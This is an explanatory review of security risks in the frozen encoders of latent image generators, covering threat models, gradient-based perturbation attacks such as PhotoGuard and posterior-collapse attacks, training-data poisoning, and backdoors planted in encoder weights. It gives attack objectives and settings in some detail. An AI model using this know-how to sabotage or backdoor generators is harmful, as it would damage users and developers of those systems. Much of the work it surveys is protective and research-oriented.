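# Security risks of fixed pretrained encoders in latent generative models

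## What is the fixed encoder in a latent generative model, and who could attack it?

A latent generative model produces images, video or sound in two steps. It first generates the latent, a small array of numbers that describes the output in compressed form, and then expands it into the finished image, video or recording. Most contemporary generators of images, sound and video work this way, according to Dieleman's *Generative modelling in latent space* (2025). *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the design remains the norm for large text-to-image systems such as the Seedream and FLUX families.

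An autoencoder consists of two neural networks, an encoder that compresses pictures into latents and a decoder that reconstructs pictures from them. Developers usually train the autoencoder first, then keep its weights fixed while training the generator. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) calls the finished autoencoder "a static interface for the diffusion model". The generator learns only from what passes through this interface, so anyone who can predict or alter the encoder's output also has some influence over the generator.

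### The two stages of training

The standard version comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), the work behind Stable Diffusion. Let x be an image with height H, width W and three colour values per pixel. The encoder E turns x into a latent z = E(x), a smaller grid of height h and width w with c numbers, called channels, at each position. The decoder D turns the latent back into an image, D(z) = D(E(x)), which should look like x. The ratio f = H/h = W/w is the downsampling factor.

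In the first stage, developers train E and D together using several losses. A pixel loss penalises differences between x and D(E(x)), a perceptual loss compares features that another pretrained network extracts from the two images, and an adversarial loss rewards reconstructions that a rival network cannot distinguish from real images. Many autoencoders add a weak penalty that pulls the latents towards a standard bell-curve distribution, which is where the name variational autoencoder, or VAE, comes from. A VAE's encoder outputs a mean and a spread, and the latent is then drawn at random from that distribution. For Stable Diffusion, the developer madebyollin reports in public notes on these autoencoders that using the mean alone makes no difference in most cases, so for practical purposes each image has one latent.

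The second stage begins once E and D are finished. Developers pass each training picture through E and train a denoiser, a network that predicts the noise in a corrupted latent. Each training step takes a latent z, picks a random time step t, draws random noise ε and mixes the two into a noisy latent z_t = α_t z + σ_t ε, where α_t and σ_t set how much of the latent and how much noise go into the mixture. The loss is

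L = 𝔼[ ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c(y))‖² ], with z = E(x).

Here ε_θ is the denoiser, θ is its weights, y is the caption, and c(y) is the array of numbers that a text encoder produces from the caption. The double bars with the square give the squared distance between the true noise and the predicted noise, and 𝔼 is the average over pictures, captions, time steps and noise. Training changes θ to make L small, but the correction stops at z, so E stays fixed.

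Many newer systems use a variant called flow matching. Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX models, writes the noisy latent as (1 − t)E(x) + tε and trains the network to predict ε − E(x). The frozen encoder E appears in the same place in both formulas.

To make a picture from a text prompt, the model starts from random noise, applies the denoiser repeatedly until a clean latent remains, and runs D once. The denoiser operates on latents, not pixels. The encoder runs during training and whenever a user supplies a picture, for instance to edit it, but not when the model generates from a text prompt alone.

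### What compression discards

The first Stable Diffusion autoencoder has f = 8 and four channels. A 512 × 512 colour image holds 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 values, and its latent holds 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384, which is 48 times fewer. Stable Diffusion 3 uses 16 channels, so its latent for the same image holds 65,536 values, which is 12 times fewer than the image.

Those ratios count numbers, but a latent number can carry more information than a pixel value, so it is better to compare bits. At the usual 8 bits per colour value, the picture holds 6,291,456 bits. The 48-fold latent, stored at 32 bits per number, holds at most 524,288. There are therefore vastly more possible pictures than possible latents, and enormous numbers of pictures must share a latent exactly. But nearly all possible pictures are meaningless static, so this doesn't prove that any two meaningful pictures share one.

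Near any given picture, the encoder behaves approximately like a linear map from 786,432 numbers to 16,384. Such a map has at least 786,432 − 16,384 = 770,048 independent directions in which the input can change without changing the output. An attacker therefore has many ways to alter pixels while leaving the latent almost unchanged. The approximation holds only for small changes, so it does not guarantee that two very different photographs can have the same latent. Experiments are needed to show whether they can.

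In ordinary use, this loss is the purpose of the encoder. In Dieleman's example of a dog in a field, a good latent keeps the structure of the dog's eyes but records little more about the grass than that it is grass. The original and its reconstruction often look identical side by side, but switching back and forth between them reveals many differences in the grass. The decoder "generates new detail to fill in the gaps", as madebyollin puts it.

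*Disguised Copyright Infringement of Latent Diffusion Models* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) argues that because the compression is deterministic, two training images can have similar latents and still look very different to a person. The paper calls an image built to exploit this a disguise, meaning that it looks like one picture but has nearly the same latent as another.

### Why developers keep the encoder fixed

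Latent diffusion models were first developed to reduce computation. Rombach and colleagues noted that the strongest diffusion models working directly on pixels took 150 to 1,000 days to train on a single V100 graphics processor, and that generating 50,000 samples from one took about five days on a newer A100. In their comparison on inpainting, the task of filling in masked parts of an image, latent models ran at least 2.7 times faster than a pixel model and scored better on quality. They could also train the autoencoder once and reuse it for many generators, which saves more computation and gives all of them the same encoder.

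The other reason to keep the encoder fixed is stability. If the encoder keeps changing, the denoiser has to learn a moving target. Worse, the encoder can learn to produce latents that carry no information, because those are the easiest to predict. In *SpeeDiff*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of simply adding the encoder's and denoiser's losses and training everything at once. They used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, with lower scores being better. After 80 passes through the ImageNet photo collection, this naive joint training scored 33.95, against 13.02 for the usual two-stage training. The latents had collapsed into a few narrow peaks, so the denoiser predicted them almost perfectly, but the pictures decoded from its predictions were still far from the originals.

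Zhang and colleagues then fixed the problem. During training, they decode the denoiser's estimate of the clean latent and penalise pixel differences between the result and the real picture, which brought the score to 5.79. With a new architecture and some guidance from a pretrained vision network, it reached 1.69. With the same additions but the denoising loss blocked from reaching the encoder, the score was 3.47, so letting the loss through now helps. The claim that encoders must stay fixed for training to work is therefore out of date.

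Joint training has not eliminated fixed encoders. *RoAR-VAE* (2026) explains that an earlier joint method, REPA-E, blocks the denoising loss from reaching the encoder because that loss shrinks the latents. In its text-and-image experiments, *GenFirst* (2026) trains the encoders jointly with a generator, then freezes them and trains a new, larger generator from scratch. Even if developers train an encoder jointly to the end, it stops changing when they release the model. Joint training denies an unchanging encoder to target to anyone tampering with the generator's original training data, but it doesn't hinder attacks on the finished system.

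Some recent models generate pixels directly, without an image autoencoder, so attacks on an image encoder's latents don't apply to them. The survey *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) covers several, including JiT, PixelDiT and HiDream-O1-Image.

### Encoders borrowed from image recognition

In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (October 2025), Zheng, Ma and colleagues replaced the VAE's encoder with a pretrained vision network. Their default was DINOv2, which learned general-purpose visual features from images without labels. They also tried SigLIP2, trained on images with text, and MAE, trained to fill in hidden patches. The vision network stays frozen from the start. Developers first train a decoder, with much the same pixel, perceptual and adversarial losses as before, and then train the denoiser on the vision network's features.

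For a 256 × 256 picture, the encoder outputs 256 tokens, one per patch, with 768 numbers each. That makes 196,608 values, as many as in the picture. Standard denoisers initially performed poorly on such wide latents. One large model scored an FID of 23.08 on them, compared with 7.13 on Stable Diffusion latents. Zheng and colleagues traced part of the problem to the denoiser's internal width, which must be at least as large as the number of values per token. With a wide enough denoiser and some changes to the noise settings and the decoder, they reached an FID of 1.51.

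Others quickly adopted the idea. *Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Tong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied it to free-form text prompts with a frozen SigLIP-2 encoder. On a test of how well pictures follow prompts, the model learned about four times faster than a matched one built on the FLUX VAE. A second version of the design, RAEv2, takes features from many layers of the frozen encoder at once. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) reports that it reconstructs pictures much better without retraining the encoder. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) applies the approach to simulated game-like environments, using the newer DINOv3.

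Black Forest Labs compared four autoencoders on the same 256 × 256 ImageNet pictures. The latent sizes below follow from the channel counts the company reports. PSNR, in decibels, measures how closely each rebuilt picture matches its original, and higher is better. Reconstruction FID compares the rebuilt pictures and the originals only as whole sets.

| Autoencoder | Values in the latent | Reduction | PSNR | Reconstruction FID |
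|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion VAE | 4,096 | 48-fold | 25.1 | 0.65 |
| FLUX.1 VAE | 16,384 | 12-fold | 31.1 | 0.18 |
| FLUX.2 VAE | 32,768 | 6-fold | 31.5 | 0.11 |
| Representation autoencoder (DINOv2) | 196,608 | none | 18.8 | 0.61 |

The representation autoencoder in the last row has by far the largest latent and the least exact reconstructions, although as a collection its pictures look about as natural as Stable Diffusion's. Because the latent is so large, the counting argument for collisions does not apply to this design, but the reconstructions still lose pixel detail. Black Forest Labs attributes this to the encoder, which was not trained to preserve pixels. That is plausible, though we can't tell from a poor reconstruction alone whether the encoder lost the detail or the decoder failed to use it. How easily two different pictures can share a latent has to be tested separately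 for these models and for VAEs.

### Four kinds of attacker

Attackers on the encoder differ mainly in what they control. They may control the images given to a model, the model's training data, or the encoder's weights, or they may have only a public copy of the encoder. One person can have several of these kinds of access. "Attacker" is a technical term and does not imply ill will. An artist who adds a faint perturbation to a painting so that image generators cannot edit or imitate it properly uses the same methods as a saboteur.

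#### Control of the input image

Someone who controls the input image can exploit the encoder whenever a model takes a picture as input. The usual tool is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as a standard attack on image classifiers. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still treats it as the benchmark. Aimed at an encoder, one step looks like this:

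x_{k+1} = Π( x_k − a · sign ∇ₓ‖E(x_k) − z_target‖² ).

The attacker chooses a target latent, z_target, for the altered picture. The gradient ∇ₓ shows whether slightly raising or lowering each colour value in the current picture x_k would increase the distance to that target. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every value by a small step a in the opposite direction. If a value has changed by more than the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any pixel, the operation Π brings it back within that limit. With a budget of 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a value that began at 120 must end between 112 and 128. The attacker repeats this process until the latent is close enough to the target. To push the latent away from its original position instead, the attacker moves the values in the direction that increases the distance from that position.

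Mądry and colleagues had good reason to trust the method. When they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, the runs ended at very similar loss values, so a better starting point would have gained little. Their networks were small classifiers for handwritten digits and thumbnail photographs, so the finding may not hold for an autoencoder. But because the encoder is fixed, an attacker can run the computation offline for as long as it needs, and the result stays valid until someone changes the weights.

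#### Control of training data

An attacker who supplies training images does not need to tamper with the model. Lu and colleagues point out that a fixed encoder makes such an attack realistic because its weights exist before the generator's training starts and the public can download them. The attacker can work out in advance which latent each image will produce, and so what the denoiser will learn from. They can use this to disguise images or to poison the training data, which means adding crafted examples to change what a model learns.

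Control over a large pretraining collection is hard to get, since any one contributor supplies a tiny share of it. Personalisation is far more exposed, because it teaches an existing model a new subject from a handful of pictures. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, introduced a method called textual inversion that uses three to five images and leaves every weight of the model untouched. It adds one invented word to the model's vocabulary and searches for the embedding v, the list of numbers standing for that word, that makes the ordinary latent diffusion loss smallest on those images:

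v = argmin 𝔼[ ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c(y))‖² ],

where each caption y is a phrase such as "a photo of" followed by the new word. The images enter this formula only as latents. Whatever the encoder discards cannot affect v, however obvious it is to a human eye. For this reason Lu and colleagues use textual inversion to read out what a picture's latent contains.

*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li et al., 2022) also needs only three to five pictures, but it retrains the generator. The captions pair a rare string of characters with a general word such as "dog", and about 1,000 training steps, which take about five minutes on one A100, tie the string to the particular dog. A second loss term trains the model on its own pictures of other dogs so that it can still generate them. In the paper's user study, participants judged DreamBooth more faithful to the subject in 68% of cases and textual inversion in 22%. When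 the generator is a latent model, the encoder again converts the subject's photographs to latents before the training loss is computed. With either method, an attacker who supplies the photographs supplies everything the model learns about the subject.

#### Control of the encoder's weights

Anyone who trains, alters or distributes the encoder can change the function E itself. They could store private data in the weights or plant a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal is present.

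Many people are in a position to attack the encoder. madebyollin's list includes versions of the Stable Diffusion autoencoders that companies and hobbyists have retrained, shrunk or repaired for lower numerical precision. Nothing on the list suggests tampering, but several parties may have handled the file a user downloads. Some of the popular variants change only the decoder, so the latents stay the same. Representation autoencoders involve more parties, because the encoder comes from a separate vision project whose developers may not have had image generation in mind. A backdoor planted in that encoder would carry over into the generative model.

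#### A public copy of the encoder

The weakest attacker cannot inspect the target system and has only downloaded an encoder like the one it probably uses. This attacker computes a perturbation on the downloaded encoder and hopes that it also works on the target.

Lacking direct access to the target is a real handicap when attacking ordinary classifiers. One of Mądry and colleagues' hardened networks kept 64% accuracy against attacks computed without direct access to it, and 46% against the strongest attacks computed with access. Reusing a public encoder can remove this handicap. If the target runs the public weights unchanged, the attacker's copy produces the same latents as the target's encoder. The attacker still knows nothing about the denoiser, but may not need to if the attack works by choosing the latent. If the developers trained their own encoder, an attack computed on the public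 one may not work.

Researchers have also used public autoencoders to attack other kinds of model. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) encodes a picture with the Stable Diffusion VAE and adjusts the latent until the decoded image misleads a stand-in classifier, with the aim of fooling other classifiers as well. Because the method targets classifiers, it is not evidence of a weakness in any image generator.

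## How can an invisible change to an image mislead the encoder?

Someone who controls a model's input image can use the gradient attack from the previous section to steer the image's latent. Researchers tried this on small autoencoders years before Stable Diffusion, with mixed results. It worked much better on the large encoders that came later, where researchers mostly used it to protect photographs and artwork from AI editing.

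### Early attacks on autoencoders

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, tried to make an autoencoder reconstruct one picture as a completely different one. For an original x and a target x_target, they searched for the distortion d that minimises

Δ(E(x + d), E(x_target)) + C‖d‖.

Here Δ measures how far apart the two latents are, and the constant C sets how heavily the search penalises distortion. An initial version of the attack targeted the decoder's output, but it only blurred the reconstruction. Targeting the latent worked better because everything the decoder receives must pass through it.

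Even so, the autoencoders were hard to fool. Distortions too small to notice, which can mislead classifiers, left their reconstructions of handwritten digits and photographs of house numbers almost unchanged. Getting very close to the target took heavy distortion. Across 25 pairs of pictures, each gain in similarity to the target required a roughly proportional increase in distortion. Tabacof and colleagues found the same proportionality inside classifiers, but a classifier, unlike an autoencoder, ends by converting its scores into probabilities, and at that step a modest shift in score can flip the label.

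Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, described how an attacker could profit from this. Suppose a sender and a receiver save bandwidth by sharing a VAE and transmitting only latents. The attacker can't interfere with the transmission but has a copy of the VAE, and posts what looks like a picture of a kitten on a web page. When the sender encodes the picture and sends its latent, the receiver decodes it into a request to pay money into the attacker's bank account. The same attack could work on stored pictures, for example in a surveillance system that compresses its video before analysing it.

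The scenario was hypothetical, and the experiments were more modest. Kos and colleagues altered pictures of house numbers to try to make other digits decode as zeros. When they targeted the latent, about 85 of 100 attacked pictures decoded as convincing zeros, compared with about 5 of 100 when they targeted the decoder's output. The latent attack was also three to four times faster because it doesn't run the decoder. On small pictures of faces, though, the output attack did slightly better. The changes were not always invisible. Of twelve attacked house numbers they examined closely, eleven decoded as zeros, but two of the altered inputs already looked like zeros, and two more could pass for either the original digit or a zero.

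*Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders* (Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle, 2018) compared several designs on a common scale, on which values near 100 mean that an attack gains almost nothing. A simple VAE scored 25 against latent attacks and 27 against output attacks. The most resistant network, a version of DRAW that builds up its picture over 16 passes, scored 95 against latent attacks but only 47 against output attacks, so testing it with latent attacks alone would have made it look much safer than it was.

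### PhotoGuard's encoder attack

The idea found a practical use once people could edit any photograph by typing a sentence. *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj et al., 2023) proposed that people add a protective perturbation to their photographs before posting them. The method, PhotoGuard, aims to stop diffusion models from making manipulation easy. It doesn't try to make manipulation impossible, since anyone with Photoshop and enough skill can still fake a picture.

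When a user edits a photograph with a latent diffusion model, the model encodes it, adds noise to the latent, removes the noise under the guidance of the prompt, and decodes the result. PhotoGuard's encoder attack interferes at the start of this process. It looks for the change δ that solves

δ = argmin ‖E(x + δ) − z_target‖², subject to ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ b.

The condition on the right prevents any colour value from changing by more than the budget b. Salman and colleagues suggest using the latent of a plain grey image as z_target. The protected photograph looks normal to a person, but the encoder maps it to a latent close to that of the grey image, so the denoiser starts without much of the information about the original scene.

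They set the budget b to 16 on the scale from 0 to 255, which they chose to be large enough to disrupt editing but too small for people to notice. They then ran 200 steps of projected gradient descent with a step size of 2. The computation needs only the encoder's weights from the model, because the objective doesn't include the prompt or the denoiser.

The encoder attack's main weakness is that the model still follows the prompt. In one example, when a user asks the model to turn a photograph of two men watching tennis into a wedding picture, the result still shows two men in wedding suits, though with visible flaws. Salman and colleagues therefore built a stronger version, the diffusion attack, which replaces E in the objective with the entire editing process and the target latent with a target picture. With this attack, the wedding suits no longer appeared. But computing gradients through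 every denoising step exhausted the 40 gigabytes of memory on their largest graphics processor, so they used only a few steps.

They tested both attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 60 edits. For each, they compared the edit of the protected photograph with the edit of the original. SSIM measures how well the local structure of two pictures matches. Lower SSIM and PSNR values mean more disruption, as does a higher FID.

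| Change added to the photograph | FID | SSIM | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise of the same strength | 82.57 | 0.75 | 19.21 |
| Encoder attack | 130.6 | 0.58 | 14.91 |
| Diffusion attack | 167.6 | 0.50 | 13.58 |

Any change to the input shifts the edit a little, so random noise is the right comparison. The encoder attack changes the edit clearly more than noise does, and the diffusion attack changes it even more. For each photograph, the team searched for a random seed that gave a realistic edit of the original, then reused that seed on the protected version. This isolates the effect of the perturbation, but a real forger could keep trying other seeds and prompts until one worked.

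Salman and colleagues acknowledged that cropping, rotating or filtering a photograph might remove the protection. They also expected the protection to fail on future models. To address this, they proposed that developers train each new model to react to the existing perturbations, which would amount to a deliberate backdoor that protects the people in the photographs.

### Why many tiny changes add up

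Tabacof and colleagues needed heavy distortion to mislead a small autoencoder, while PhotoGuard disrupts a much larger one with changes that people barely see. This is partly because PhotoGuard only has to spoil an edit, which is easier than producing a particular picture. The size of the input probably matters too.

The previous section counted the directions in which the pixels can change without moving the latent. PhotoGuard needs directions in which the latent moves as much as possible. Let J_ij be the amount by which latent number i changes when colour value j rises by one unit. For small changes,

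E(x + δ)_i − E(x)_i ≈ Σ_j J_ij δ_j.

If no δ_j may exceed b in size, the sum is largest when every δ_j has size b and the same sign as J_ij, which gives b Σ_j |J_ij|. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, giving a typical total of b √(Σ_j J_ij²). When a latent number depends equally on n colour values, the aligned change is √n times as effective as the random one, or 100 times as effective for n = 10,000.

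This explains why random noise makes a poor attack. Kos and colleagues found that, on handwritten digits, noise of the same magnitude as their perturbations left the reconstructions almost unchanged. The same reasoning fits the difference between the early and later results, since each digit has 784 values and a 512 × 512 photograph has 786,432. But the factor of √n is an upper limit for a single latent number. The attacker has to move all 16,384 latent numbers with the same set of pixels, and the best change for one may be wrong for another. The argument also depends on latents varying smoothly, so it doesn't apply directly to tokenizers, which round their output to discrete codes.

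### Is the encoder or the denoiser the weak part?

An edited picture depends on both the encoder and the denoiser, and several protection methods from 2023 attacked the two together. AdvDM, for example, changes the pixels to raise the denoiser's training loss, and Mist combines that goal with a target latent like PhotoGuard's. In *Toward Effective Protection Against Diffusion Based Mimicry Through Score Distillation*, Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023) concluded that the encoder was almost entirely responsible for the damage.

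They first measured how far each attack moved the latent, using 600 pictures of anime, artworks, landscapes and portraits. They normalised pixels and latents to make them comparable, then divided the largest change in the latent by the largest change in the pixels. For AdvDM, Mist and PhotoGuard, the latent moved much more than the pixels, by up to about ten times. This is expected for PhotoGuard, whose stated objective is to move the latent. The AdvDM result is more informative because its objective doesn't include a large change in the latent, yet following its gradient produced one.

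Next, Xue and colleagues left out the denoiser. They encoded an attacked picture, decoded it straight away, and compared the result, D(E(x + δ)), with what the full editing process produced from the same picture. Both showed the same kind of damage. AdvDM produced distorted, garish colours, while Mist and PhotoGuard left traces of their target image. So the damage is already present in the latent before the denoiser runs. However, the evidence is a set of example pictures rather than a measured correlation, and some resemblance is to be expected because the main editing tests added only a fifth to a third of the full noise, which preserves much of the encoder's output.

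In the most direct test, Xue and colleagues attacked the denoiser alone by perturbing the latent instead of the pixels, again trying to raise the denoiser's loss. They allowed changes nearly ten times as large as the pixel budget, on the normalised scale, but the denoiser's noise predictions stayed reasonable. In further trials they raised the latent budget from 16 to 32 and then to 256, and the edited pictures still resembled the input pictures. They also attacked a diffusion model that works on pixels and has no encoder, with the usual budget of 16, and that attack failed too. They suggest that the denoiser may be hard to attack because its input contains random noise, and a perturbation has to work for every draw of that noise.

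They then used the finding to make the attacks cheaper. By the chain rule, the gradient that AdvDM follows is, up to a weighting, the average of

(ε_θ(z_t, t) − ε) · ∂ε_θ/∂z_t · ∂z_t/∂x.

The first factor is the denoiser's error, and the last carries the gradient back through the encoder to the pixels. The middle factor is the derivative of the denoiser itself, which takes by far the most computation. Xue and colleagues dropped it, a shortcut known as score distillation sampling. This cut memory use from about 16 gigabytes to 8 and the time per picture from about 65 seconds to 30. The protection remained about as strong. At the strongest edit setting, the FID was 297 with the full method and 299 with the shortcut, compared with 84 for unprotected pictures. If the attack had worked by exploiting the denoiser's sensitivity, removing that factor should have weakened it. But the denoiser still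 has to run forward to supply the error, so it still influences the direction of the attack.

The attack also works in reverse. Xue and colleagues lowered the denoiser's loss instead of raising it, which should make the picture easier for the model to handle, but the edits came out blurred. They attribute the blur to the lower loss pulling the picture towards an average of the training data. The 53 respondents to their survey ranked this version above AdvDM, Mist and PhotoGuard, both for how natural the protected pictures looked and for how well it spoiled the edits.

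#### A later test with DreamBooth

All of this work covered either editing single images or textual inversion, which doesn't change the model's weights. DreamBooth retrains the denoiser, so a perturbed latent might do more harm there. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this on Stable Diffusion 2.1 in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*.

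They took an existing attack on DreamBooth, which alternates between fine-tuning a stand-in model and updating the perturbation, and applied it to latents instead of pixels. They saved the perturbed latents to files and gave DreamBooth these in place of the encoded photographs, so the encoder played no part in the attack. When decoded, the perturbed latents showed portraits with an odd change of style. After 500 training steps, the fine-tuned model produced portraits much like the decoded ones, so it had learned what was in the latents and had not broken down. Whether the text encoder was trained or frozen made no significant difference.

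This agrees with Xue and colleagues, but the experiment is small, and Yang and colleagues report it with pictures rather than numbers. The comparison is also uneven because they limited the latent change to 16/255, the same limit that pixel attacks use for pixels. Xue and colleagues had shown that a pixel attack within that limit can move the latent much further, so the latent attack may have failed partly because it changed the latent less. Xue and colleagues also tried larger latent limits, which answers this objection for editing but not for DreamBooth.

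Yang and colleagues also attacked 200 images given to a denoiser that works directly on pixels, and compared the network's internal signals for the clean and attacked versions, block by block. The signals hardly differed in the first half of the network, diverged sharply midway through the second half, and became similar again before the output. The researchers think the cause may be the network's shortcut connections, which carry information from early blocks directly to late ones and so dilute the disturbance.

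In the same work, however, Yang and colleagues altered a pixel-based denoiser's output with an attack that targets fine texture and the network's estimate of how much noise remains. When they ran celebrity portraits through that denoiser and then trained DreamBooth on the results, the new portraits had an FID of 81.15, compared with 69.06 for an attack that only raised the denoiser's loss. PhotoGuard's diffusion attack also suggests that denoisers are vulnerable, since it outperformed the encoder attack by targeting the final image. There is good evidence that the encoder is the easier target, but the denoiser has been shown to be robust only against attacks that people have tried on it, and most of those used its ordinary training loss.

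### The posterior collapse attack

If the encoder is the weak part, an attacker may not need the rest of the model. PhotoGuard's encoder attack already worked this way. *A Grey-box Attack against Latent Diffusion Model-based Image Editing by Posterior Collapse* (Guo, Lei and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea further with an attack that uses only the VAE's encoder, which holds 3.39% of the model's parameters.

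The attack is named after posterior collapse, a well-known failure in VAE training in which the encoder gives the same uninformative output for every picture. This happens when the penalty that pulls latents towards a standard bell curve dominates the other losses. Guo and colleagues deliberately cause the collapse in a trained encoder, one picture at a time.

Their target is a bell curve with mean zero and a tiny variance v, which they set to 10⁻⁸. They measure the distance to it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

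L_KL = ½ Σ_i [ (σ_i² + μ_i²)/v − 1 + ln(v/σ_i²) ].

Here μ_i and σ_i² are the encoder's mean and variance for latent number i. The sum is zero when every mean is 0 and every variance equals v. The attacker lowers the sum by projected gradient descent on the pixels, under a perturbation budget of 16. The attacker doesn't need a target picture, because the goal is the same for every photograph.

Because v is so small, the term μ_i²/v outweighs everything else. madebyollin notes that the variances in Stable Diffusion's autoencoder are already tiny, so the attack gains little by changing them. In practice, the attack mostly pushes every latent number towards zero, which is close to PhotoGuard's objective with a blank latent as the target.

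Guo and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with five prompts, including an empty one, "add some snow" and a request for a watercolour. With the empty prompt, the edited pictures completely lost the structure of the originals. On LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look to people, the attack scored higher than PhotoGuard, Mist, AdvDM and Xue and colleagues' method for every prompt. With the empty prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.5, it scored 0.62 and PhotoGuard scored 0.56. But on FID, the attack scored highest only for the snow prompt. Every method ran for only 40 steps, whereas PhotoGuard normally uses 200 and Xue and colleagues had used 100, so some of the other methods might have done better with more steps.

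The more important question is whether a perturbation computed on one encoder works on another. Xue and colleagues found that perturbations made on Stable Diffusion 1.4 also worked on versions 1.5 and 2.1, but these versions probably share the same encoder, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems. Guo and colleagues describe the autoencoder of version 2.0 as essentially a fine-tuned copy of the earlier one, and according to the model card *Improved Autoencoders*, fine-tuning changed only the decoder, to stay compatible with existing models.

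Stable Diffusion XL is a harder test of whether a perturbation still works on a different encoder. According to madebyollin, its autoencoder was retrained from scratch with the same architecture and code, and its latents are totally incompatible with the older ones. Guo and colleagues computed perturbations on the version 1.5 encoder and tried them on 100 pictures with both Stable Diffusion 2.0 and XL. Their attack beat the other four on all five measures. But they rescaled each measure so that the best method scores 1 and the worst 0, so the scores show how the attacks rank, not how much damage survived the move to a new encoder.

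All the latent models in these experiments, including Stable Diffusion XL, use four latent channels. Stable Diffusion 3 and the FLUX models use 16 or more, with autoencoders that their developers trained separately. A larger latent preserves more of the picture, which might make it harder for an attack to remove the picture's content, but it also gives an attacker more values to alter. Results from the four-channel models don't show which effect is stronger.

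### The dispute over Stable Diffusion's autoencoder

In 2024, a widely read Reddit post claimed that the original Stable Diffusion autoencoder had a defect separate from its vulnerability to gradient attacks. This autoencoder is called kl-f8, after the KL penalty in its training and its downsampling factor of 8. The post said that the autoencoder's developers got the KL penalty wrong, and that as a result it was "smuggling global information about the image through a few pixels" of the latent. The post listed Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, Stable Video Diffusion and DALL-E 3 among the affected models.

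Normally, each position in the latent mainly encodes its own 8 × 8 patch of the image. If a few positions also affected the whole image, for example by setting its brightness, an attacker could change the entire picture by altering one small patch, instead of perturbing every pixel as PhotoGuard does.

In a detailed reply, Ethan Smith accepted the post's observations, agreeing that changing the values for one 8 × 8 patch can affect other patches. He disagreed about how much this matters, arguing that the post relied on a single example and presented it in a way that didn't show the size of the effect. He also rejected the idea that the weak penalty was a mistake. He said the makers chose it deliberately because they cared more about exact reconstruction than about a neatly organised latent space, and that they kept just enough of the penalty for neighbouring latents to decode to similar pictures.

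madebyollin's notes give each side something. They confirm that the encoder produces a bright spot in the latent and that it gets worse at higher resolutions, so the oddity is real and an attacker could probably make it more pronounced by supplying a larger picture. But they also report that the autoencoder's attention layer, which lets every position draw on every other and would be a natural channel for global information, does little and can be switched off. Either the global effect is small, as Smith says, or it travels by another route.

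None of the attacks above depends on the bright spot. Smith's point about magnitude matters most for security, because a patch would be a serious vulnerability only if it controlled the rest of the picture rather than shifting it slightly. A single example can't show which of these effects a patch has. The dispute also concerns an older design that Stable Diffusion 3 no longer uses. The company FAL trained its own 16-channel autoencoder and disabled the attention layer in it.

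## Do encoders that produce discrete tokens have the same weakness?

The attacks described so far all changed a continuous latent. Some image generators instead use a tokenizer, an encoder that outputs discrete codes. A network learns to predict these codes one after another, as a language model predicts words, and a decoder turns them into an image. The first DALL-E, Parti and Chameleon work this way. Researchers began attacking these tokenizers directly only in 2026, and mostly in models that classify or describe pictures.

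### How vector quantization works

Most image tokenizers use vector quantization. The encoder first produces a list of numbers h for each token, just as a continuous encoder would. The quantizer compares h with a fixed set of vectors e_1, …, e_K, called the codebook, and outputs the index of the nearest one:

q = argmin_k ‖h − e_k‖.

The decoder then receives e_q in place of h. Developers usually train the encoder, codebook and decoder together, and then have good reason to keep the encoder and codebook fixed. In *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation*, Jovanović, Labiad and colleagues (2025) adapted tokenizers to carry watermarks without changing the encoder or codebook, because changing what the codes mean would harm a generator that had already learned to use them.

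Suppose a codebook has only two codes, e_1 = 0 and e_2 = 1, so the boundary between them is at 0.5. If an attacker raises h from 0.30 to 0.40, the quantizer still maps it to e_1, so the decoder's input doesn't change and the attack has no effect. But if the attacker raises h from 0.49 to 0.51, the quantizer maps it to e_2, and the decoder's input jumps from 0 to 1, which is 50 times the change in h.

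Real tokenizers give an attacker many chances to flip a token. TiTok turns a picture into 128 tokens. If each had an independent 5% chance of lying close enough to a boundary to flip, the chance that none could be flipped would be 0.95¹²⁸, or about 0.14%. However, TiTok's codebook has 8,192 codes, so a token that barely crosses a boundary lands on a neighbouring code, which may decode to almost the same thing. The two-code example therefore exaggerates the harm a single flip can do.

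### Rounding as a defence

Luu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization*, rounded the inputs of software agents to protect them from tampering. Their defence works best with few codes, because each code then covers a wider range of inputs, but a small codebook loses detail. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, had already found that this trade-off is severe for photographs. Rounding pixel colours protected classifiers of handwritten digits, whose pixels fall into well-separated groups, but colour photographs needed many closely packed codes, so small changes easily pushed pixels from one code to another. Image tokenizers have to reproduce photographs, so they probably face the same problem.

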